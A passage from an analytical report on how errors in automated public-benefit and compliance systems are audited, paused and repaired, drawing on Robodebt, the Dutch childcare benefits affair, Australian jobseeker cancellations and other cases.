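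If the agency never finishes the five hardest cases and reports only closed ones, the average falls to 18 days. The age of the oldest open case reveals the delay because it increases every day the case stays open. *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, a GovInsider opinion article by AI specialist Roney Lima do Nascimento, recommends publishing the 90th percentile and the age of the oldest unresolved case for any service that refers difficult cases to people. Nascimento also suggests a 30-day trial before launch, after which the agency sets a maximum age for cases in the queue.

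An audit can also measure redress latency for people who never appeal. If auditors discover in December that a notice sent in February was wrong, the recipient's redress latency is already about ten months.

### Where automated errors begin

Finding the cause of an error may require lawyers and managers as well as programmers. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas examined 71 US federal and state court dockets involving challenges to automated decisions about disability, unemployment and food benefits. Errors arose when agencies translated legal requirements into computer logic, and Gules-Guctas traces them to flawed data, poor design choices and the inherent limits of the system.

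Cases from other countries fit these categories. The travel records in the British child benefit checks were flawed data, and Robodebt's averaging was a design choice. A fixed rule that can't take account of someone's circumstances is an inherent limit. Gules-Guctas concludes that such errors are a governance problem, which agencies should address through coordinated legal, organisational and technical oversight instead of troubleshooting afterwards.

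Court dockets have the same weakness as other appeals data, because they cover only disputes that someone took to court. The 71 dockets are a good guide to what auditors should look for, but they can't show which kind of error is most common.

### The checks that missed 985 unlawful cancellations

Australia's jobseeker system had many quality checks, but none of them caught that the computer was still cancelling payments automatically after Parliament made cancellation discretionary in April 2022. As soon as an official recorded that someone had no reasonable excuse for a persistent failure, the computer cancelled the payment. The person lost at least four weeks' income and had to apply again.

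The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains why nobody noticed. The employment department's policy team assumed its lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the new law. Services Australia asked about the change from "must" to "may" while the bill was in draft, but accepted the department's assurance that nothing would need to change.

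The later checks relied on the same assumption. The Ombudsman couldn't be sure that the department's software tests checked the system against the law as well as the department's own rules. Services Australia had a process for finding decisions that legislation didn't support, but its staff believed it supported these.

All 985 cancellations, affecting 964 people, were unlawful, so a reviewer could have found the defect by comparing any one of them with the amended law, and a larger sample would not have helped. Auditors therefore need to work from the statute rather than the agency's manual, and at least one of them should be a lawyer from outside the program.

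Auditors' independence is hard to guarantee. Disability News Service's *DWP forced to release report that includes ‘outrageous’ revelation* (2026) reports that the DWP admitted the auditors checking its benefit assessment reports were on secondment from the private companies involved. Direct access to records also matters, because it lets auditors draw a sample without relying on the agency to supply it. After Robodebt, an Australian bill proposed letting the Ombudsman's investigators access agencies' computer systems remotely, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*. The Auditor-General already had direct access to those systems.

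### A rule for stopping

An audit protects people only if someone acts on its findings. A stop rule needs a threshold, a named person with the authority to pause the system, and a test the system must pass before it restarts.

Suppose an agency considers an error rate of 2 percent tolerable and 5 percent unacceptable, and auditors check 400 decisions a month. In some months, the error rate in the sample will be higher or lower than the true rate by chance. The table shows how often different thresholds would trigger a pause.

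| Pause if auditors find at least | Chance of a pause if 2% are wrong | Chance of a pause if 5% are wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 errors | 28% | Over 99% |
| 15 errors | 2% | 90% |
| 20 errors | Under 0.1% | 53% |

A threshold of 10 would halt a tolerable system every three or four months, while 20 would let an unacceptable one continue about half the time. Fifteen is a reasonable compromise, but the threshold should be lower when each error does more harm, so a system that stops people's income needs a lower one than a system that sends reminders.

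An agency should pause the system in three other cases, whatever the error rate. The first is a proven error older than the agency's limit, such as 90 days. The second is a queue in which cases have waited too long, which Nascimento also proposes as a trigger for adding staff or pausing the automation. The third is serious doubt about whether the system is lawful, because an unlawful rule makes every decision under it defective.

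The Australian case shows why legal doubt needs its own deadline. Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have paused them in September, but found that it should have acted without delay once it had the draft. If a rule had required a pause whenever legal doubt lasted more than 30 days, the cancellations would have stopped by the end of October 2023. At the average rate, that would have prevented about 300 of the 985 cancellations.

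The person with authority to pause the system also needs an incentive to do so. In this case, the head of the department had that authority all along. It is safer to make the pause automatic once the threshold is reached, unless that person signs and publishes a reason for continuing, so that a named person is responsible for any delay. The oversight body that the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended could hold a similar power in case the department fails to act.

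A pause has to take effect everywhere. After the department's first pause, another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under a related provision. The department first mentioned the pause publicly in November 2024, in a data release. In February 2025, seven months after the pause, Services Australia was still warning jobseekers that their payments might be cancelled. The second Ombudsman report also notes concerns about cancellations under the related provision, citing a Guardian analysis that puts the number of people affected above 300,000.

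Restarting a system is risky because repairs can introduce new errors. The department found one fault in the jobseeker system in April 2020 and another in June 2021. It released fixes for both in August and September 2023, and those fixes caused a third fault that led to 99 incorrect penalties. Tests before a restart should therefore include past cases the system got right as well as those it got wrong. After that, auditors should check at least 300 new decisions before any of them take effect. Finding no errors would indicate an error rate below about 1 percent.

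The Ombudsman recommended that cancellations not resume until the department's head was satisfied that the errors had been fixed and the system would comply with the law. The aim is right, but the recommendation leaves the judgment to the department that missed the problem. It would be stronger if an outside auditor also had to agree. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system in June 2025 and could give no assurance about the integrity of its decisions. The employment department (DEWR) later promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* to remove automated decisions where the law requires it.

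### How long real pauses took

A more recent pause in Australia came much faster. Employers who don't pay their workers' compulsory retirement contributions in full and on time owe a penalty called the superannuation guarantee charge (SGC). In 2026 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) sent employers letters about charges they appeared to owe. *‘Aggressive’ SGC letters from the ATO come rolling in* (Tse, 2026) reported a practitioner's criticism of the letters on 21 September. By late October the ATO was answering questions in Parliament about alleged data-matching failures (Tse, 2026, *ATO faces the music over alleged incorrect SGC data saga*).

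On 17 November the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, said that the ATO had paused the letters "as they improve those processes" (Tse, 2026, *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations*). His statement describes an intention to improve but doesn't include a test for when the letters could restart.

| System | Warning | Pause | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt averaging | Tribunal ruling, 8 March 2017 | 19 November 2019 | 986 days |
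| Australian jobseeker cancellations | Outside lawyers, September 2023 | 4 July 2024 | 278 to 307 days |
| Australian superannuation letters | Press report, 21 September 2026 | By 17 November 2026 | At most 57 days |
| British child benefit checks | Calls and complaints, by mid-October 2025 | End of October 2025 | About two weeks |

These warnings are of different kinds, and some agencies may have had earlier ones. But the two slow cases began with confidential warnings and the two fast ones with public complaints. Employers also have accountants to complain for them, while a jobseeker who has just lost a payment often has nobody. Four cases can't prove that publicity made the difference, but the pattern is a good reason not to let the decision to pause a system depend on who complains loudest.

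It is still unclear how reliable the ATO's letters were. *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations* (Santhebennur, 2026) reports that the ATO says it doesn't use AI to make compliance decisions, but simple data matching can also produce false debts. The ATO says that more than $7 billion of the $120 billion owed to workers each year goes unpaid, and it has collected $2.2 billion in these charges. Pausing the letters may delay money that workers are owed. Neither the complaints nor the amount collected shows what share of the letters was wrong, but checking a random 400 of them would give a good estimate.

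### Britain's test of a model for choosing benefit reviews

The DWP is testing an AI model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026). The department says staff will make all decisions. Researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

The model is for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claim is correct. A review may find that someone is receiving too much or too little benefit, or has committed fraud (Welfare Benefits Unit, *Targeted Case Review*). *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the reviews, reports that the scheme has grown quickly since 2022 and that millions of claimants will go through it in the coming years.

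In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the department didn't use algorithmic risk scores to select these reviews, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024), so the test is a change of policy. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals proved justified, and how the results varied by protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department didn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it included no breakdown. The answer is consistent with the test, because a case review isn't a fraud investigation, but a reader could easily have concluded that no such model existed.

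The department's earlier model, which looks for fraud in requests for advance payments, shows how hard it is to evaluate a system without a random sample. In a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the department said the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 risky requests, which staff then rejected. It estimated fraud in advances at between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 and between zero and £60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap, so fraud could have risen. According to Beyond the Vote's summary of the letter (2026), the department has no formal programme of random checks on advances.

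An audit of the new model should start by adding randomly chosen claims to the ones it selects. Staff should review them without knowing which is which, because they might otherwise look harder at the model's choices and make it seem better than it is. Suppose they review 1,000 claims of each kind and find errors in 300 of the model's choices and 100 of the random ones. The model found errors three times as often as random selection, but 700 of the people it selected had to go through a review despite having done nothing wrong.

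The random claims also show what the model misses, because some of them will be claims it rated as safe. To use them for a fair test of bias, auditors should look only at people whose claims are correct and compare how often the model would select them in each group. If it would select 2 percent of one group and 4 percent of another, auditors would need about 1,140 correct claims from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, so a small pilot could easily miss it.

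According to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*, a senior official at the department previously told MPs that analysts who weren't running the systems would oversee the checks for bias, and that the department would publish the results. For the new model, those results should include how long people with correct claims waited for their reviews to end, and whether their payments continued in the meantime. Before it sees any results, the department should also publish its threshold for stopping the test, so that it can't choose one the model has already met.

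## How are thousands of wrong decisions undone?

Pausing a system prevents new errors, but the old decisions stand until someone reverses them. An agency can wait for people to apply and then examine each case, or it can use its own records to find every decision the defect affected and correct them together. The Netherlands relied on applications after its childcare benefits affair. About 16,000 parents are still waiting for a decision on part of their compensation, seven years after the country's highest administrative court abandoned the rule that had ruined many families.

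### Full repayment over a missing €100

Dutch parents pay their childcare provider and receive a benefit that covers most of the bill. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance and checks the claim later. From 2013, the office used a risk-scoring model, trained on earlier cases, to choose which applications its staff should check. Staff couldn't see why an application had received a high score.

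Pi, Lichner and colleagues write in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) that the model treated dual and foreign nationality as risk factors. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority had found, more precisely, that the model scored whether an applicant was Dutch, and that the office had also unlawfully kept records of people's second nationality.

The model only selected people for checks, and it didn't select all the victims. Fraud teams also investigated childminding agencies and treated all the agencies' customers as suspects. In 2014 the office stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven, without first establishing that each family had done anything wrong.

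The repayment rule caused much of the financial damage. If parents couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the bill, the office reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose a nursery charges €12,000 and the benefit covers 90 percent. The parents owe the remaining €1,200 but can prove they paid only €1,100. A proportionate correction would recalculate the benefit on €11,900 of proven costs and reclaim €90. Under the Dutch rule, the office would reclaim all €10,800, or 120 times as much. The office also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which disqualified them from an affordable repayment plan.

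Parents could object, but the office left many objections undecided long after the legal deadline. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of the Eindhoven families and recommended compensation, but the first payments came more than two years later.

Faster appeals would not have helped most parents, because the courts applied the same rule. The judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, interpreted the law as requiring full repayment until 23 October 2019, when it ruled that the office could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had actually paid. In 2021 it acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

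A parliamentary committee held hearings in 2020 and published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that December. The committee blamed officials, ministers, parliament and judges, and the cabinet resigned the next month. A second inquiry examined the government's wider fraud policy. Its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

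### The second queue

The government initially tried to pay victims quickly. In December 2020 it decided that every recognised victim would receive at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and the government recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims.

Officials then reconstructed each family's benefits year by year to see whether it was owed more. They had finished by February 2026, according to Tweede Kamer's *Toeslagen* (2026), a letter from the responsible minister to the Dutch House of Representatives. Recognised victims had received €40,400 on average. Individual assessment, which took five years, had therefore added an average of about €10,400 to the minimum payment, though some families received much more.

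Those payments may not cover everything a family lost. Parents can claim further compensation if, for example, they lost their job, home or health because of the debt. In March 2026 about 19,000 parents had made such a claim and 3,300 had a settlement or decision, which left 15,700 waiting, according to parliamentary answers published by berthub.eu. Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026), a Council of State announcement of 2 December, put the number still waiting at about 16,000, so the queue was no shorter than in March. In mid-August the benefits office was working on only 2,770 of these claims.

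Most parents can choose between two main routes to compensation. A foundation called SGH listens to a parent's story and uses it to work out the damages. In the government's online service, MijnHerstel, parents list their losses themselves. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month and that SGH takes three times as long, but four in five parents choose SGH. Some of them first have to wait for SGH to start. Moinat (2026) put that wait at 180 days in the parliamentary questions *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*.

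The government wants to make an offer to every eligible parent by the end of 2027. SGH closes about 300 claims a month and would have to close at least 675 to keep that target within reach. The higher rate would close about 10,100 claims between October 2026 and December 2027, which would take until the summer of 2029 at the current rate. By October 2026 the government expected to miss the target, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026), and the minister told parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. The estimated cost of the whole operation had already grown from about €500 million in 2020 to more than €5 billion by 2023.

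### Why repair became slow

An assessor can calculate a refund from what the office took, but calculating further damage requires knowing what would have happened without the debt. If a mother lost her job in 2016, the assessor has to decide whether the debt caused it, how long she would otherwise have stayed and what she would have earned. Few families keep evidence of this for ten years. A strict standard of proof would repeat the original injustice, because many parents became victims when they couldn't produce old records. But assessing each story without strict proof takes time and judgment.

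A committee led by Chris van Dam, who had chaired the 2020 parliamentary inquiry, advised the government in January 2025 to simplify the system. According to Tweede Kamer (2026), the committee recommended two routes and one generous set of fixed amounts for different types of harm. The government adopted the plan but kept an individual calculation for complicated losses. In late September 2026 that calculation became a third route, which parents can move to from the other two. The Council of State says the design of this route is still unclear. Each new option may suit some families better, but it also gives others a reason to wait before choosing.

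Objections create another queue. In October the minister wrote that the 2027 target was under pressure partly because decisions on objections to the earlier assessments were slow (letter reproduced in 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade*, 2026). Much like the system it was meant to repair, the repair operation therefore has its own initial decisions, appeals and backlog.

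The usual Dutch penalties for late decisions have not solved this. On 2 December the Council of State confirmed that when the office is late deciding a claim for further damage, judges should normally give it two more weeks. The judges know this is unrealistic, but the office couldn't tell them how long claims generally take, and the law provides no other default. They also set the penalty for missing the two weeks at zero until 3 June 2027, because they thought a penalty would not speed up decisions and would even be counterproductive. For late decisions on objections, the office gets 60 extra weeks and owes the normal court penalty if it misses that deadline.

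The court acknowledged that the lack of a penalty is hard to reconcile with effective legal protection. Without one, the two-week limit gives parents little more than a promise of an eventual decision. A modest daily payment could at least have compensated them for the wait.

Money cannot undo some of the harm. *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (1848.nl, 2026) reproduces a government letter about victims' children whom the authorities removed from their homes. The number of people with a claim may also grow. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026) contains parliamentary questions about a ruling, published on 25 November, that holds the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

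### Robodebt refunds and compensation

Australia handled refunds separately from compensation. In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund all debts based wholly or partly on averaged income. People didn't have to apply or prove that their debt was wrong, though some had to update their bank details. Services Australia began paying refunds in July 2020, about eight months after the government had stopped relying on averaging. The Federal Court later said that the government had recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 people through these debts.

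The agency used bulk correction. The method of calculating the debts was unlawful, so the agency only had to find the debts based on it and return the money. Some recipients probably did owe something, and they got a refund too. Recalculating every debt from old payslips would have identified those cases but made everyone else wait.

The refunds didn't compensate people for years of hardship. A 2021 class-action settlement added $112 million, or about $300 for each of the 381,000 people. The Robodebt Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the settlement hadn't taken into account, and the claimants' lawyers reopened the case. On 23 June 2026 a judge approved a further $548.5 million settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million of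 it, an average of $3,800 each.

The payments are due before the end of 2026, more than six years after the refunds began. The 125,000 claimants are about a quarter of the 526,000 people in Carney's count, some of whom may not have been eligible.

Compensation can cause a new debt if the benefits agency counts it as income. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests. Any compensation scheme for people on benefits needs such an exemption in place before the first payment.

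### Michigan, the Post Office and speed cameras

Michigan also returned money before it paid compensation. By August 2017 the state's unemployment agency had reviewed its fraud findings and refunded about $21 million. The class action over how it had seized people's property ended in a $20 million settlement, announced in October 2022. The settlement covered only people from whom the state had taken money, not all of the more than 40,000 it had wrongly flagged. Even a few thousand dollars each would be little compensation for those who had gone bankrupt.

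Britain has relied more on individual claims in the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office pursued sub-postmasters because of faulty accounting data. The 555 claimants in *Bates* settled for £57.75 million in 2019, but legal and funding costs left them about £20,000 each. The Post Office opened a scheme for other sub-postmasters in 2020, and the government later added separate schemes for the 555 claimants and for people with quashed convictions.

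These schemes began by assessing losses individually. From 2023 the government also offered fixed sums, which eventually reached £600,000 for people with quashed convictions and £75,000 for most others. People could accept the fixed sum or ask for a full assessment. By mid-2025 the schemes had paid more than £1 billion to over 7,000 people, some of whom had lost their money two decades earlier.

A recent British case was technically much simpler. In December 2025 National Highways, the government company that runs England's motorways and major roads, disclosed a fault in some cameras that enforce variable speed limits. The cameras and the roadside signs were about ten seconds out of sync, so a camera could enforce a limit that drivers hadn't yet seen. The company counted about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021. Police were to contact the drivers, refund their fines and remove penalty points.

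The drivers didn't need to prove anything, because the times of the photographs and the sign changes identified the affected cases. But the earliest errors were already about four years old, and many drivers had presumably paid without suspecting a fault. Removing the points doesn't restore a job that someone lost along with their licence, or refund a higher insurance premium.

| Repair | How it identifies people | Speed | What it leaves out |
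|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt refunds | Agency's own records | Began about 8 months after averaging stopped | Hardship and other losses |
| Robodebt settlement of 2026 | Registration in a class action | Payment due about 7 years after averaging stopped | People who didn't register |
| Dutch recovery operation | Application, then individual assessment | About 16,000 still waiting after 7 years | Further damage, for those still waiting |
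| Michigan refunds | Agency's review of past findings | About $21 million by August 2017 | Bankruptcies and credit damage |
| Horizon schemes | Mostly application, with fixed offers or assessment | Began in 2020 and still paying in 2025 | Losses above the fixed offer, for those who accept it |
| Speed-camera cancellations | Camera and sign records | Up to about 4 years before discovery | Insurance costs and lost jobs |

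The quickest repairs in the table returned money or cancelled penalties already in official records. Compensation for other losses took much longer, whether or not the government used fixed sums.

### How long do disputes over AI last?

Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes in which people made demands of those who build or use AI systems. They found 87 candidates by searching a public database of AI incidents, two earlier academic studies and news reports, then narrowed these to cases with identifiable opponents and specific demands. They stopped adding cases when they found no new patterns.

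Thirteen of the disputes began and ended in the same calendar year, and 16 were still continuing in 2026. The median duration is two years if the continuing disputes are counted as ending in 2026, so the true median is at least two years.

Disputes over government benefits lasted much longer than the others. All five in the sample, from Arkansas, Idaho, Jordan, Missouri and the Netherlands, lasted at least five years, compared with only five of the other 38. The Idaho case began in 2012 with a lawsuit over a formula that set budgets for disabled people's care. A 2017 settlement required the state to replace the formula, but in March 2025 a court found the state in contempt for its delays, and the replacement was still incomplete in 2026.

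By contrast, the British government took only days to abandon the algorithm that had lowered nearly 40 percent of A-level grades in 2020. It already had teachers' assessments for every student, so it could replace all the results at once. Pi and colleagues find that such quick resolutions occurred when the harm was obvious, an institution was clearly responsible and an alternative was easy to adopt.

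The study's durations are not a good measure of redress latency. It lists the Dutch affair as lasting eight years, which leaves out most of the recovery operation. A dispute can also end without any correction. A hunger strike outside an AI company and an open letter asking for a pause in AI experiments are both listed with a duration of zero, although neither achieved its aim. A wage-theft case against McDonald's is also listed as zero, even though the study's summary describes the proceedings as ongoing.

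The sample also favours disputes that attracted journalists, lawyers or researchers, so it can't show how long a typical wrong decision lasts or what share get corrected. Five benefits cases are too few for a reliable average, but they do show that a court victory or settlement can come many years before the repair.

### What should an agency pay without being asked?

An agency usually knows what it took from each person, so it should refund that money, along with any penalties and interest, without requiring an application. Requiring one would exclude people who have moved, given up or never understood the debt. The agency can cancel unpaid debts and withdraw reports to credit bureaus at the same time.

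The agency doesn't know who lost a home or a marriage, so people have to come forward to claim for those losses. The agency can then offer a fixed sum for each type of harm or assess each person's actual loss. A fixed sum requires less proof. For example, someone who was evicted might only have to show the eviction notice, not what their life would have been like if they had stayed.

Bulk correction works best when the defect is visible in the records, as with the use of averaging under Robodebt or the double-counted employer in Ines's case. But if a risk score merely led officials to treat someone with suspicion, the records may not show whether the outcome would have been different without the score. The Dutch office had both kinds of problem. It could have recalculated full repayments in proportion to proven costs wherever it still had the figures, but the effects of biased selection and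 hostile treatment needed closer examination.

Bulk correction is useful even when it resolves only some cases. HMRC used payroll checks to reinstate thousands of child benefit claimants without waiting for them to respond, so staff could concentrate on families whose records were inconclusive.

### A duty to correct every case

In most legal systems, an agency that loses one case has no general duty to look for similar ones. An argument in European administrative law would create such a duty. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles every person to have EU institutions handle their affairs fairly and within a reasonable time, and similar principles bind national authorities when they apply EU law. But each person has to enforce these rights separately. If a single technical choice wrongs 100,000 people, their claims could overwhelm the courts and leave everyone waiting.

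The proposed remedy is a duty of automated redress. An agency that learned of possible harm from an automated system would have to suspend the system and correct the position of everyone affected, without waiting for them to file claims. It would also have to report the problem to a licensing authority, which would check similar systems elsewhere. Other public bodies would have to help undo the damage, because a false fraud flag can spread from one database to another. To make this possible, an agency could get permission to run a system only if it kept adequate records of the results and had a way to switch the system off.

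The duty would have removed much of the delay Ines faced after she won on day 402, and it would have required the agency to search for other people with the same double-counted wages. In Australia, Carney's first ruling would have put the department on notice.

The trigger for suspension is the hardest part to design. If any allegation of harm could suspend a national tax system, a mistaken complaint could do great damage. A better trigger would be a reviewer's finding, an audit result or legal advice that points to a defect shared across cases. The agency could then have a short period to show that the defect was limited to one case, and would have to suspend the affected function if it couldn't.

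The proposal would probably require changes to the Charter, which all EU countries would have to approve. A national parliament could act sooner by writing the duty into the law that authorises a particular system. The duty would need a deadline for refunds, because an agency could otherwise comply by starting a correction programme and never finishing it.

### Does bulk payment give the wrong people the money?

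A fixed payment gives everyone the same amount whatever they lost, and the Dutch experience suggests that it can also attract or include people who suffered no injustice. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, based on internal documents and seven closely involved sources. At €30,000 each, payments to 20,000 parents would come to at least €600 million. Drimble's *Hoe het herstel van het Toeslagenschandaal ontspoorde* (2026) reports that officials warned early on that this generosity was delaying help for the real victims.

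That is a serious cost, even if people can disagree about who counted as a real victim. But this error came from a large fixed payment and a loose test of who qualified. Returning money that an agency took unlawfully is much less risky, because its accounts record the amount and nobody else can claim it.

The size of a fixed compensation payment determines how much it overpays some people and underpays others. Suppose 10,000 people qualify, of whom 7,000 lost €10,000 each, 2,000 lost €30,000 each and 1,000 lost €150,000 each. Paying everyone €30,000 costs €300 million, close to their total losses of €280 million. But it overpays the first group by €140 million and underpays the last by €120 million.

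Paying everyone a fixed sum first, then letting people with larger losses claim a top-up, protects those harmed most. The table shows what happens under this scheme when only people with larger losses ask for an assessment and assessors can examine 500 cases a month.

| Fixed sum | People who need an assessment | Time to finish | Total payments |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10,000 | 20 months | €280 million |
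| €10,000 | 3,000 | 6 months | €280 million |
| €30,000 | 1,000 | 2 months | €420 million |

In this example, the €10,000 payment removes most of the queue at no extra cost in compensation. Raising it to €30,000 saves another four months but costs €140 million. Officials running real schemes can't predict as accurately who will ask for more. In the Netherlands, about 19,000 parents, nearly half of those the government had recognised as victims, claimed further damage, so the minimum payment didn't prevent a long second queue.

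A fixed offer can also pressure people to give up a larger claim. A sub-postmaster facing eviction may accept £75,000 today even if they would receive £200,000 after a full assessment in three years. The government could avoid this by paying the fixed sum immediately as an advance, without requiring the person to give up the rest of their claim.

Checking claims after payment can also save time. In 2025 the Dutch government said it had agreed with SGH to check damage statements afterwards instead of beforehand, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications site. It was too early to measure the effect. Auditors could examine a random sample of paid claims, and the agency could reserve full checks for the largest ones. Some people would still be overpaid, but the others wouldn't have to wait while officials looked for overpayments.
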